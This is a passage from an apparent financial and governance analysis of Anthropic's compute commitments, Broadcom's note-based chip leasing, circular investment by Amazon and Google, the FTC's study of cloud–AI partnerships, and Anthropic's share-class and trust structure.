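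The largest totals are therefore hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its figure from the prospectus amendment of 10 November, which slightly raised the earlier total of $895.4 billion. The three big cloud minimums make up less than a third of the new total. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that $213.8 billion of the earlier total was subject to termination rights or to conditions that suppliers had yet to meet, such as finding finance or a building. For example, $34.9 billion promised to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion after September 2027, so its obligations before then are firmer than its later ones.

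### Broadcom's lease and the notes that pay the rent

Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic goes further than those of the cloud providers, because Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic the money to rent Broadcom's own chips. The chips are versions of Google's TPU, a processor designed for AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*, Google owns the architecture and software, Broadcom turns the architecture into a chip design that can be manufactured, and TSMC makes the chips.

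The financing has four parts, which Rijo sets out from the contracts attached to the prospectus:

1. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a fee every quarter.
2. Anthropic can cover that fee by issuing a note to Broadcom, up to a total of $42 billion. It can never draw the money in cash or spend it on anything else.
3. The note carries 9% interest a year. Anthropic does not pay this interest as it falls due, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter.
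4. A note issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carries 13% instead.

If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and left the note outstanding for three years, it would owe about $1.31 billion at the normal rate and $1.47 billion at the higher one. On the full $42 billion, the first year's interest would be about $3.9 billion. Amazon's old convertible notes carry no interest, but Amazon has made its return on the shares they convert into.

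The higher rate makes borrowing most expensive when Anthropic is in trouble. Still, a company short of cash may prefer issuing a costly note to missing a payment, and Broadcom may prefer holding the note to taking back thousands of specialised chips. The arrangement therefore protects Anthropic against a bad year but leaves it with a larger debt afterwards.

The loan also makes Broadcom far more important as a lender than as a shareholder. Broadcom spent $1 billion on Anthropic shares in November, while the notes could reach $42 billion. Anthropic warned in a filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to Reuters, as relayed by Dina (2026) in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*. Broadcom now has a reason to encourage a larger lease, because it earns money from each additional chip, and a reason to worry about one, because it is also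 the lender.

Broadcom has since brought in outside financing. A new company set up only for this purpose will buy Broadcom processors and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries are expected to start in 2027. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the equipment. The investment firm Blackstone is providing the committed part of the second-lien debt, which has second claim.

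Broadcom appears to get paid early, but it keeps some of the risk rather than leaving it all with the lenders. It is providing "residual value support" for an amount equal to the first-lien debt. In such arrangements, the supplier typically promises to cover part of the shortfall if used equipment is worth less than expected. AI chips can lose value quickly when better ones appear, so the promise could be expensive. It is unclear how the $63 billion overlaps with the $42 billion of notes, and adding them could count some chips twice.

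### Following $5 billion around the loop

In April 2026 Amazon paid $5 billion for Anthropic preferred stock and amended its cloud contract with the company. Amazon (2026) disclosed both in the same paragraph of its first-quarter report. Suppose Anthropic spends exactly that $5 billion on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and a later funding round raises Anthropic's share price by half.

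| Step | Amazon's accounts | Anthropic's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys shares | Cash falls by $5 billion and investments rise by $5 billion | Cash and preferred stock both rise by $5 billion |
| Anthropic buys computing | Sales rise by $5 billion as AWS delivers the service, and so do costs | Expenses rise by $5 billion |
| New investors pay 50% more per share | Other income rises by $2.5 billion, with no cash received | No profit or loss on the preferred stock |

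AWS kept about 39% of its sales as operating profit in the second quarter. At that margin, Amazon would earn about $2 billion in operating profit on the $5 billion sale, after about $3 billion in costs. The margin on Anthropic's business may be lower, because large AI customers tend to get discounts.

At the end of the loop, Amazon has reported about $4.5 billion of pre-tax profit, although no customer outside the two companies has paid it anything. It has recovered its original $5 billion, spent $3 billion on running the service and acquired shares worth $7.5 billion on paper. In effect, Amazon has bought the shares with computing capacity that cost it $3 billion to supply. This can be a sensible trade, and the accounts record each step correctly, but the $5 billion of sales is not evidence that anyone else wanted the capacity.

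So far, the final step has been much larger than the others. Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026) reports operating income of $27.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and another $53.4 billion of other income, mostly from Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) judged that the gain had inflated Amazon's earnings per share and called operating income the cleaner measure. But operating income still includes profit on computing that Anthropic bought with Amazon's own money, so it removes only part of the investment's effect on earnings.

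By the end of September, Amazon valued its position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, which Cape Fear Advisors note is more than twice the ten-year spending minimum. Even if every dollar of that minimum earned AWS's average margin, the profit would be only about $43 billion, so Amazon has much more at stake in Anthropic's share price than in Anthropic's cloud spending.

Future money from Amazon would return to the company even more directly. According to Amazon's quarterly report, the remaining $15 billion of its facility depends on "delivery milestones" that Amazon itself reaches. The funding would therefore become available in steps of $5 billion as Amazon supplied the capacity that Anthropic has to pay for.

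Some of the money can return to investors without a cash payment. Zinner explains that when the old convertible notes mature, Amazon may choose to collect the principal by set-off, deducting it from what Amazon owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

### How much of the bill investors could cover

If the contracts were mostly circular, the investors' money would cover most of what Anthropic owes them. It covers less than a quarter.

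| | Amazon | Google | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested so far | $18 billion | $33 billion | $51 billion |
| Minimum Anthropic must spend | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion | $231.3 billion |
| Investment as a share of the minimum | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| Left for customers and others to fund | $92.0 billion | $88.3 billion | $180.3 billion |
| Further funding available on conditions | $15 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |
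| Left if all of that arrives | $77.0 billion | $78.3 billion | $155.3 billion |

The investment figures come from Lichtenberg and include Google's $10 billion purchase at the listing. They probably overstate how circular the current contracts are, because some of the money, including Amazon's first $8 billion, arrived before those contracts began, and Anthropic had most likely spent much of it by then. Counting only the $30 billion that the two companies have invested since March 2026 lowers the share to 13%.

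Over a single year, though, that same $30 billion is slightly more than the $27.5 billion that the two minimums average. Someone looking only at 2026 could reasonably say that nearly all the invested money returns to the investors, but over the full length of the contracts, about seven-eighths of the payments have to be funded from elsewhere. I suspect much of the disagreement comes from this difference in period.

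Dollars are also interchangeable, so nobody can tell whether a given payment to Google came from Google's investment or from a customer. It is more useful to ask whether Anthropic could have paid its computing bills without investors. It could not have done so in the first half of 2025, when Zinner puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at about twice its revenue. Investors must have funded at least half of that spending. A year later, the same costs were 55% of revenue. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in about $33.2 billion and spent roughly $18.8 billion on computing. The charge of circularity was largely right about Anthropic in early 2025 but is much weaker now.

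Much of Anthropic's computing spending also appears to go to SpaceX, which has no known stake in the company. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from a "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If Bloomberg is right, that is about half of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the quarter.

The next few years are harder to judge. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that revenue over roughly that period would be $193.6 billion if it keeps growing at the third quarter's rate, and $81.7 billion if growth continues to slow sharply. In the slower case, these obligations would take about 87% of revenue before staff costs. Anthropic could get through such a year on the cash it has raised, but it could not do so indefinitely.

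The obligations reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic's computing costs were 58 cents for each dollar of revenue. To meet the obligations at that ratio, it would need about $183 billion of revenue a year, 2.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic's customers have promised very little of the money it needs to meet its compute commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts those long commitments with contracts that let many customers cut back or leave at little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to come. It has been offering lower prices to businesses that agree to fixed minimums over several years, which would pass some of its risk on to them.

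### OpenAI's contract with Amazon

The strongest public evidence on OpenAI's commitments comes from Amazon, which has to report large deals to its shareholders. In early 2026, OpenAI expanded its $38 billion agreement with AWS by $100 billion over eight years.

| Amazon's dealings | With Anthropic | With OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending commitment | At least $110.0 billion over ten years | $138 billion, including $100 billion over eight years |
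| Invested so far | $18 billion | $15 billion |
| Further funding | Up to $15 billion | $35 billion |
| What releases it | Amazon's delivery of capacity | A US listing or specified milestones |
| Developer's grounds for ending the cloud contract | Serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy | Undisclosed |

Amazon's investment so far equals about 11% of OpenAI's $138 billion commitment, and the full $50 billion would equal 36%. For Anthropic, the figures are 16% and 30%. The two relationships look about equally circular on this measure, but the comparison is rough. Anthropic's commitment is a minimum it must pay however much it uses, while it is unclear from Amazon's description of the OpenAI deal how much of OpenAI's commitment is equally firm.

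Amazon may buy the remaining $35 billion in OpenAI shares whenever it likes. It must buy them, subject to certain terms, once OpenAI lists in the United States or reaches milestones that Amazon does not name. If Amazon has not invested the money by the end of 2028, the obligation lapses, and it could lapse sooner. A U.S. listing would therefore bring OpenAI money from Amazon, one of its suppliers, as well as from public investors.

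According to Amazon, OpenAI has agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium-based capacity, starting in 2027, and Anthropic will secure up to five gigawatts. Both developers' contracts with Amazon include obligations about the performance of Amazon's own chips. These obligations may give a developer some remedy if the chips underperform, but Amazon does not disclose whether that would be a discount, a smaller minimum commitment or a right to end the contract.

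OpenAI also buys from Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD. The announced totals for such deals can combine minimum payments with options and targets, and the companies have not disclosed the cancellation terms. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, for example, total $120.5 billion but may commit Anthropic to paying less than a tenth of that.

### Inflated demand or ordinary supplier finance

Critics of circular financing make two claims. The first is that it makes demand look larger than it is. A supplier invests in a developer, the developer orders capacity, and the supplier cites the order as a reason to build more. Rising sales then help justify a higher valuation for the developer, which makes the next investment easier.

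The effect is probably small in the cloud providers' total sales. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's yearly commitments equal 4.1% of the revenue of Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's. The effect is much larger in the order books that investors use to predict growth. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call, puts AWS's backlog of signed but undelivered business at $578 billion. If that includes all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments, these two developers, which Amazon partly owns, account for about 43% of it. The real share is probably somewhat lower, because both have already used some of the capacity.

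The critics also claim that these ties spread losses. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Amazon would lose expected sales and much of the value of its stake at the same time, and it might be left with data centres it had built for Anthropic. Broadcom could face unpaid notes, falling chip prices and a demand to pay out on its residual value support. Telecom equipment makers lost both loans and sales in the early 2000s, when network operators they had lent money to went bankrupt and stopped ordering equipment.

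The largest companies could absorb such a loss more easily than their smaller rivals. Anthropic's yearly commitment to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, equals about 39% of Akamai's annual revenue. Its yearly commitment to Nscale, a data-centre company, is about 23 times Nscale's annual revenue. Nscale still has to find financing for its capacity, so it could fail before Anthropic owed it most of the money. The conditions that protect Anthropic from paying for missing capacity leave much of the risk with companies like these.

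Defenders reply that suppliers have always financed their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, for example, and nobody concludes from this that the buyers don't want the cars. The buyer's ability to repay without borrowing again is what matters. Anthropic (2026) justified its April agreement with Google and Broadcom by citing "the exponential growth we have seen in our customer base", and its revenue so far supports that claim.

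The short-term capacity Anthropic bought in the third quarter is stronger evidence because it cost much more than comparable capacity under the long contracts. A company with idle processors would have little reason to pay that premium. The purchases suggest that Anthropic was short of capacity in 2026, but they don't show that it will need everything it has ordered for 2030.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, cites the $63 billion financing as further proof, saying it "validates that there is capital available" for the growth in computing. The banks' part of the deal is weak evidence of this, since Broadcom is supporting an amount equal to their first-lien debt. Blackstone's money is stronger evidence, because it ranks behind the banks and does not appear to have the same support.

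A few figures in Anthropic's future accounts would help settle the argument. The critics' case would be stronger if Anthropic began making shortfall payments for capacity it did not use, or if it paid much of its rent with Broadcom notes while its revenue slowed. It would also be stronger if Amazon, Google and Microsoft were buying a large share of Claude for their own use. Sales through their cloud marketplaces would not support the case in the same way, because that money comes mostly from outside customers.

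The evidence so far supports the defenders on Anthropic's current demand, but it also supports the critics on the risk of shared losses, because Anthropic's obligations run for a decade or more and most of its customers have promised very little. The defenders' case would be stronger if customers signed long contracts and if lenders financed Anthropic's chips without a guarantee from the company selling them.

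## Investors' rights to information, consultation and control

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have no say in electing its directors. They may still have rights over the company, because investors can negotiate contractual rights that their shares do not carry. For an investor that also builds AI models, some of these rights may be more valuable than a vote.

### What a contract can add to a shareholding

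*Information rights* entitle an investor to financial data, such as monthly accounts and forecasts, or to technical data, such as how a model performs and what hardware it needs. *Consultation rights* oblige the company to tell the investor about a major decision in advance or hear its views, but the company still makes the decision. *Consent rights* are stronger because the company cannot act until the investor agrees. Investors in private companies often ask for consent rights over a sale of the business or an issue of new shares.

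An investor may also appoint a *director*, who votes on the board and owes legal duties to the company, or an *observer*, who attends meetings and usually sees the same papers but cannot vote. An observer does not generally owe the company these duties, so the company relies mainly on a confidentiality agreement to protect what the observer hears. A *licence* lets the investor use the company's models or other intellectual property. A cloud provider with a broad enough licence could keep selling a developer's models, or build on them, even if the two companies fell out.

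Anthropic's investors had some of these rights before the company went public. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that shareholders with voting preferred stock chose one of the seven directors. Under an earlier version of the company's charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. Since 61% of a seven-member board meant five directors, the four chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could not have approved such a decision alone. Anthropic has not published the agreement that listed these decisions. Amazon and Google probably did not help choose this director, since press reports described their shares as nonvoting even then.

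US securities rules now limit what Anthropic, as a listed company, can tell selected shareholders before it tells the market. But they generally allow disclosure to someone who has agreed to keep the information confidential, so a supplier can still learn Anthropic's plans through a commercial contract. The supplier may then have to avoid trading Anthropic's shares until the information is public.

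### What the FTC found in the contracts

Companies rarely publish their partnership contracts in full. The broadest evidence on them is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's early partnerships. In January 2024, the FTC sent orders to the three cloud providers, OpenAI and Anthropic under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions about their business without a specific law-enforcement purpose.

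The orders covered the agreements, including side letters, and each company's reasons for signing them. They also covered how far each company influenced its partner's decisions about product launches, prices, staff and who could access products, as well as senior managers' documents on exclusivity and privileged access going back to January 2022. The companies supplied material until September 2024, so the findings predate Microsoft's investment in Anthropic and Amazon's in OpenAI.

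| Right or arrangement | What staff found | Partnerships |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | The cloud provider receives part of the developer's revenue | More than one |
| Consultation | The provider's executives can advise the developer | At least one |
| Advance notice | The developer tells the provider about important decisions beforehand | At least one |
| Parity | The provider's cloud gets new models no later than the developer's own service | At least one |
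| Core technology | The provider has access to some models, training methods or source code, in certain cases with a right to test or sell them | More than one |
| Staff exchange | Employees of one company work inside the other | At least one |
| Reporting | The contract requires the companies to exchange financial and performance data | At least one |

Each row may come from a different contract, so the findings together do not describe a typical partnership. But the study covered only three partnerships, and two of them were Anthropic's, with Amazon and Google. If more than one partnership gave the cloud provider access to core technology, Amazon, Google or both had some access to Anthropic's. Staff do not separate the kinds of access by company, so that access may have been little more than hosting Claude for resale.

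The parity term limits how a developer can sell its models. A developer might want customers to buy a new model directly, which would save it the cloud provider's fee. Under the term that staff describe, the developer could not launch the model on its own service first, or keep a substantially better version there to attract customers. One provider called simultaneous release its "core ask" and also sought equal features, prices and marketing. The term protects the provider's resale business but removes one of the developer's main ways of competing with its reseller.

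Technical knowledge reached the cloud providers in several ways. One of the five companies called employees placed inside the partner "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. One provider listed "pretraining algorithmic insights", meaning lessons about the first and most expensive stage of training, among possible collaborations. At least one provider could also see its partner's model outputs. It planned to train its own models on them, which can help a weaker model imitate a stronger one, and expected this to speed up its development.

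At least one provider also saw weekly revenue trends and customer numbers for the developer's direct sales. A provider would normally know what customers spend through its own cloud, but a developer's other sales are much harder for an outsider to see. The provider could use this information to judge which products are worth copying.

The developers also benefited, since they got technical support from the providers' engineers and could influence the design of the providers' chips. At least one developer sought training data from its investor's products. A developer might reasonably have agreed to disclose a lot in return, especially when processors were scarce.

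### The risks staff named, and the commissioners' disagreement

FTC staff named three areas to watch, the first being access to computing power and skilled staff. A provider that owned part of one developer might favour it over others when chips were scarce, and a developer's exclusive contract could deprive rival clouds of a large customer. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity. Smaller customers therefore lacked capacity, but a general shortage would have had the same effect without any favouritism.

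Staff also worried about the cost of changing suppliers. Spending commitments and exclusivity terms can tie a developer to one cloud, and so can software written for chips that only that cloud offers. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's Azure cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later.

The remaining concern was that a provider might use confidential information to compete with its partner. In one internal document, a company described the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research.

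The study is much stronger evidence of what the contracts allowed than of harm to competition. Staff had the companies' own documents to establish what the contracts allowed, but they did not collect the evidence from rivals or customers that they would have needed to judge harm. They also did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

Staff had to protect trade secrets, so they combined or anonymised findings and redacted passages of the study. The missing details include the names of companies in many quotations, the size of some computing discounts, the subjects on which one developer had to consult its investor, and part of a passage on whether a cloud provider might eventually buy its partner. Without the names, readers can't tell whether a particular right belonged to Amazon, Google or Microsoft unless one of the companies has disclosed it elsewhere.

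All five commissioners voted to let staff issue the study, but they disagreed about its implications. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said in the FTC's announcement that such partnerships can tie developers to one provider, expose confidential information, and deprive start-ups of resources they need to build AI. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) accepted much of the description of the partnerships but dissented from the whole section on competition risks. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson joined that statement and wrote his own, which Holyoak joined.

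Holyoak valued the study because it described the partnerships in more detail than the public had seen before. The documents left "no doubt about the significant roles" of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI markets. But Holyoak also wanted the agency to act cautiously, since its enforcement decisions affect companies' incentives to innovate. For future work, Holyoak suggested examining whether contracts between cloud providers and AI developers restrict speech in consumer products.

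Holyoak's short statement mostly refers to Ferguson's concerns and does not rebut the competition risks one by one. The commissioners therefore seem to have disagreed more about how much a regulator should infer from the contracts than about what the contracts contained.

### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

More is publicly known about Microsoft's rights at OpenAI than about any other cloud provider's rights over a developer. The investor Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. Microsoft later held an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership.

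Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board and with it its place at board meetings. According to a company statement quoted by the FTC, Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its main partners. The change was probably smaller than it looked, because Microsoft had never had a vote as an observer. It would mainly have lost the chance to hear directors argue about decisions before making them.

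Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were more important. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation", and that it had the people, computing capacity and data to do so. If he was right, Microsoft could have kept developing the technology as well as selling the existing models.

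Such a licence protects an investor if the developer fails. It also improves the investor's bargaining position while the developer is doing well, because an investor that can keep the technology has less to lose if the partnership ends. OpenAI still had some leverage, since a licence to existing models does not guarantee that the people who built them will stay and build the next ones.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also contained a clause on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the original clause, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover systems from that point on. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. Billions of dollars depended on a term that researchers define differently. The companies have since renegotiated their partnership, and the terms now in force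 are unconfirmed. Nadella's account of Microsoft's rights also predates the renegotiation, so it is a poor guide to what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's newest models.

Microsoft has lost at least one of its early rights, as it is no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It held that position from 2019, and the companies reaffirmed it in 2023, but OpenAI now has very large contracts with Amazon and others. A developer can evidently negotiate its way out of a restrictive term once it has grown enough to attract other suppliers.

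### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which separate votes from ownership to an unusual degree.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
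| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None unless the law requires it | Yes |

Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, so someone who bought every Class A share on the market still could not elect a director without the founders' support. Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' majority by issuing more stock.

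Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two ways the founders would lose this control. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the company that holds it. A founder can stay in that company after giving away nearly all of their ordinary stock, so control could last long after the founders' financial stake has shrunk.

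Chief executive Dario Amodei also votes two charities' Anthropic shares, according to the contracts that Rijo examined. Those votes would matter most if the founders were deadlocked or the Class F share no longer existed.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be independent of the founders and the investors. Anthropic describes its trustees as "financially disinterested" people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. One of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic listed.

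The trust has the right to elect a majority of the board but may not always hold one. By loops's count, it had filled three of its four seats in early October 2026. Its directors therefore made up half of a six-member board, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. Zinner notes an additional approval requirement for one of the trust's four seats.

Other limits on the trust are harder to assess. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together. The employees' Class E shares would presumably help them do so. According to loops, the agreement that governs the trust is not public, but loops supposes that it also lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. The trustees must notify a board committee of new appointments, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has put its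 president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The notice requirement does not let the committee block appointments, but her seat there makes the founders and the trust less separate than the share classes alone would suggest.

Even together with the other suppliers, Amazon and Google therefore cannot replace Anthropic's directors or outvote the founders, however many Class N shares they buy. The exception for votes required by law is narrow. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, it generally includes charter changes that would harm the class's own rights. Amazon and Google hold most of the Class N shares, so together they could probably block such a change.

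The arrangement could matter more once most of the founders have left, because Class A holders would then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and Amazon's shares gain votes when it sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. KSL reports that by then the directors would serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. A large new shareholder would therefore need several elections to replace all three, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

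None of this makes Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers. Their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing, which delivery milestones release money and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner points out that having these rights does not prove that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic, but the directors still have to take them into account. For example, a board that the trust controls can refuse a request from Google about a new model, but it cannot quickly replace Google's processors, and Anthropic would still owe Google the minimum payments.

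Anthropic's voting structure protects it well against a takeover but much less against commercial pressure. It leaves decisions to people whom the suppliers did not choose, and who could accept a loss of money or computing capacity for the sake of safety when directors chosen by Amazon might not. However, the structure does not reduce that loss.

### The conflicts Anthropic warns about

Anthropic's warning about partners that hold several roles at once applies to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies compete with Anthropic, which gives them a reason to misuse their position, and their other roles could make it possible for them to do so.

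| Partner's role | What it could learn | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Revenue, forecasts and plans that Anthropic shares with its backers | Later instalments of conditional funding |
| Supplier | How much capacity Anthropic needs, where and when | Processors, or timely delivery of them |
| Reseller | Prices, contract terms and which models customers prefer | Prominent placement and sales effort for Claude |
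| Customer | How Claude performs in the partner's own products | Future purchases |

Some of these entries follow from the role, while others match specific warnings in Anthropic's prospectus. In passages that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic says its partners may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon and Microsoft already hold stakes in one such competitor, OpenAI. Anthropic also says its partners might learn things about its operations that help them compete with it.

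It is hard to judge from a prospectus how likely any of this is. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning may describe something that has never happened. But Anthropic has little reason to embarrass partners that supply its chips and sell its models, and would probably choose cautious wording even if it had complaints.

The FTC study, which ends in 2024, shows that investors received financial information about their partners. It contains no finding of misuse, such as a provider using the information against its partner, and an investor with billions of dollars in a company has legitimate reasons to follow its revenue.

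Withheld capacity would be harder to detect. A data centre can open late because of power or construction problems, and Anthropic might not be able to tell an ordinary delay from a decision to serve another customer first. Amazon and Google would lose heavily on their stakes in Anthropic if they denied it the processors it needs, but Microsoft has a much smaller stake and so has less to lose.

The evidence for the reseller's conflict is firmer. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces in the first nine months of 2026, and Anthropic says the providers have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" on their platforms. At least one provider in the FTC study compared sales of its own models with sales of other developers' models and used the results in business decisions. Supermarkets do much the same when they decide which own-brand products to sell. The practice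 becomes misuse if the provider has promised to keep the data from the team that builds its own models, but FTC staff do not say whether any provider made such a promise.

A cloud provider that buys an AI developer's models mostly learns what any large customer would. Amazon reportedly chose Claude for a new version of its Alexa voice assistant, which would let it compare Claude with its own Nova models on real requests. Amazon could then move the work to Nova, and Anthropic would lose the sales, but it would not be improper for Amazon to change suppliers after a fair trial.

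The closest thing to a documented case is the cloud provider's plan to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Staff discuss the plan under the data that the partnerships allowed companies to share, so the developer may well have agreed to it. Staff redacted the names, so the partner might have been OpenAI or Anthropic. Without the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether the plan breached it or was part of what the provider had paid for.

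Khan, who opened the inquiry that led to the study, remains worried. In November 2026, she told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had concerned regulators, Lichtenberg reports. The evidence supports her claim that conflicts exist, since Anthropic acknowledges them and the FTC's documents show sensitive information passing to companies that compete with their partners. It does not yet show that any of those companies used its position to harm a developer. A harmed developer might prefer to settle the matter privately, because a public complaint could endanger its funding, computing capacity and much of its sales.

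## How ownership bears on the choice of suppliers and sales channels

An investor can use the terms of its investment to influence where a developer buys computing and where it sells its models. Because the developer agrees to these terms when the investment is made, the investor doesn't need a vote or a later request that the developer's board could refuse.

### Exclusivity, first refusal and tied money

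In 2019 OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider, so Microsoft did not have to compete to supply the capacity OpenAI needed as ChatGPT grew. Because Anthropic had two cloud providers as investors from 2023, neither could have had the same complete control over its supply.

In January 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a looser arrangement for new capacity, which gave Microsoft a right of first refusal. OpenAI could look for other suppliers but had to give Microsoft the chance to provide the capacity first. This can still discourage other bidders, because a rival might spend months planning a data centre for OpenAI and then lose the order to Microsoft. Rivals would mostly win the orders that Microsoft did not want.

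In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In effect, OpenAI made that commitment in exchange for the freedom to choose other suppliers.

Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's models lasted longer. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described rewritten terms in early June that left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. By late July, Microsoft had also given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026). The two articles may describe separate amendments or the same one. In October, Google Cloud began offering OpenAI's models, which put them on all three of the largest US clouds (*OpenAI Models Are Now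 On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*, Slashdot, 2026).

An investor can also tie its money to purchases. In the partnerships that FTC staff studied, the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, which staff saw as a way for the investor to limit its possible losses. Newer agreements also make future funding depend on computing. Amazon's remaining funding for Anthropic becomes available as computing capacity arrives. Zinner found that Google's remaining funding depends partly on conditions in Anthropic's compute agreements with third parties, so a contract with another supplier can affect whether Google pays. Google's agreement also sets revenue targets, but Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them, so the computing conditions may matter more.

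### Why leaving a chip is expensive

A developer's own engineering work can also tie it to a supplier. For example, Anthropic's work on Amazon's Trainium processor was part of the same deal as Amazon's investment. In November 2024, Amazon announced another $4 billion for Anthropic, which named AWS its primary training partner. Anthropic said its engineers were writing low-level code for Trainium and working with Amazon's chip designers on later versions.

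That low-level code consists largely of kernels, small programs that carry out a model's basic operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. A fast kernel keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy by fetching each piece of data just before they use it. The right timing depends on how much memory the chip has and how quickly data moves through it, so a kernel written for Trainium does not run unchanged on an Nvidia processor or Google's TPU. The developer must also decide how to split a model across thousands of chips, and the best split depends on the network that connects them.

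A company that moves a model to another kind of chip, or runs it on several kinds, has to check that it behaves the same way on each. In September 2025 Anthropic traced some of Claude's garbled or poor answers to faults specific to its TPU servers. One involved the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip.

This protects a supplier from competition. Suppose, for example, that a developer pays $1.00 for a given amount of work on its current chips, and a rival offers equally powerful chips for 10% less. If the developer's software reaches only 70% of its usual efficiency on the new chips, the same work costs about $1.29. Switching saves money only once efficiency passes 90%, and the developer must pay its engineers in the meantime. Under a contract like Anthropic's with Amazon, it would also owe the agreed minimum for the chips it had stopped using.

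Anthropic acknowledges that moving work to another cloud would take a lot of time and money and might make its computing less efficient, according to 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026), a Chinese-language report on its prospectus. But it already runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia processors, and it is adding AMD's. Because it has already paid to support several kinds of chip, it can move some work between them far more cheaply than a company that supports only one.

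TPUs tie Anthropic to Google's cloud less tightly than Trainium ties it to Amazon's. Anthropic can lease TPUs from Broadcom and plans to get more from several providers, so it can keep using its TPU software without renting only from Google's data centres, although Google still controls the chip's architecture and software. Trainium capacity comes from Amazon, so software tuned for Trainium gives Anthropic a reason to keep using both Amazon's chips and its cloud.

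### Investments and supply contracts in order

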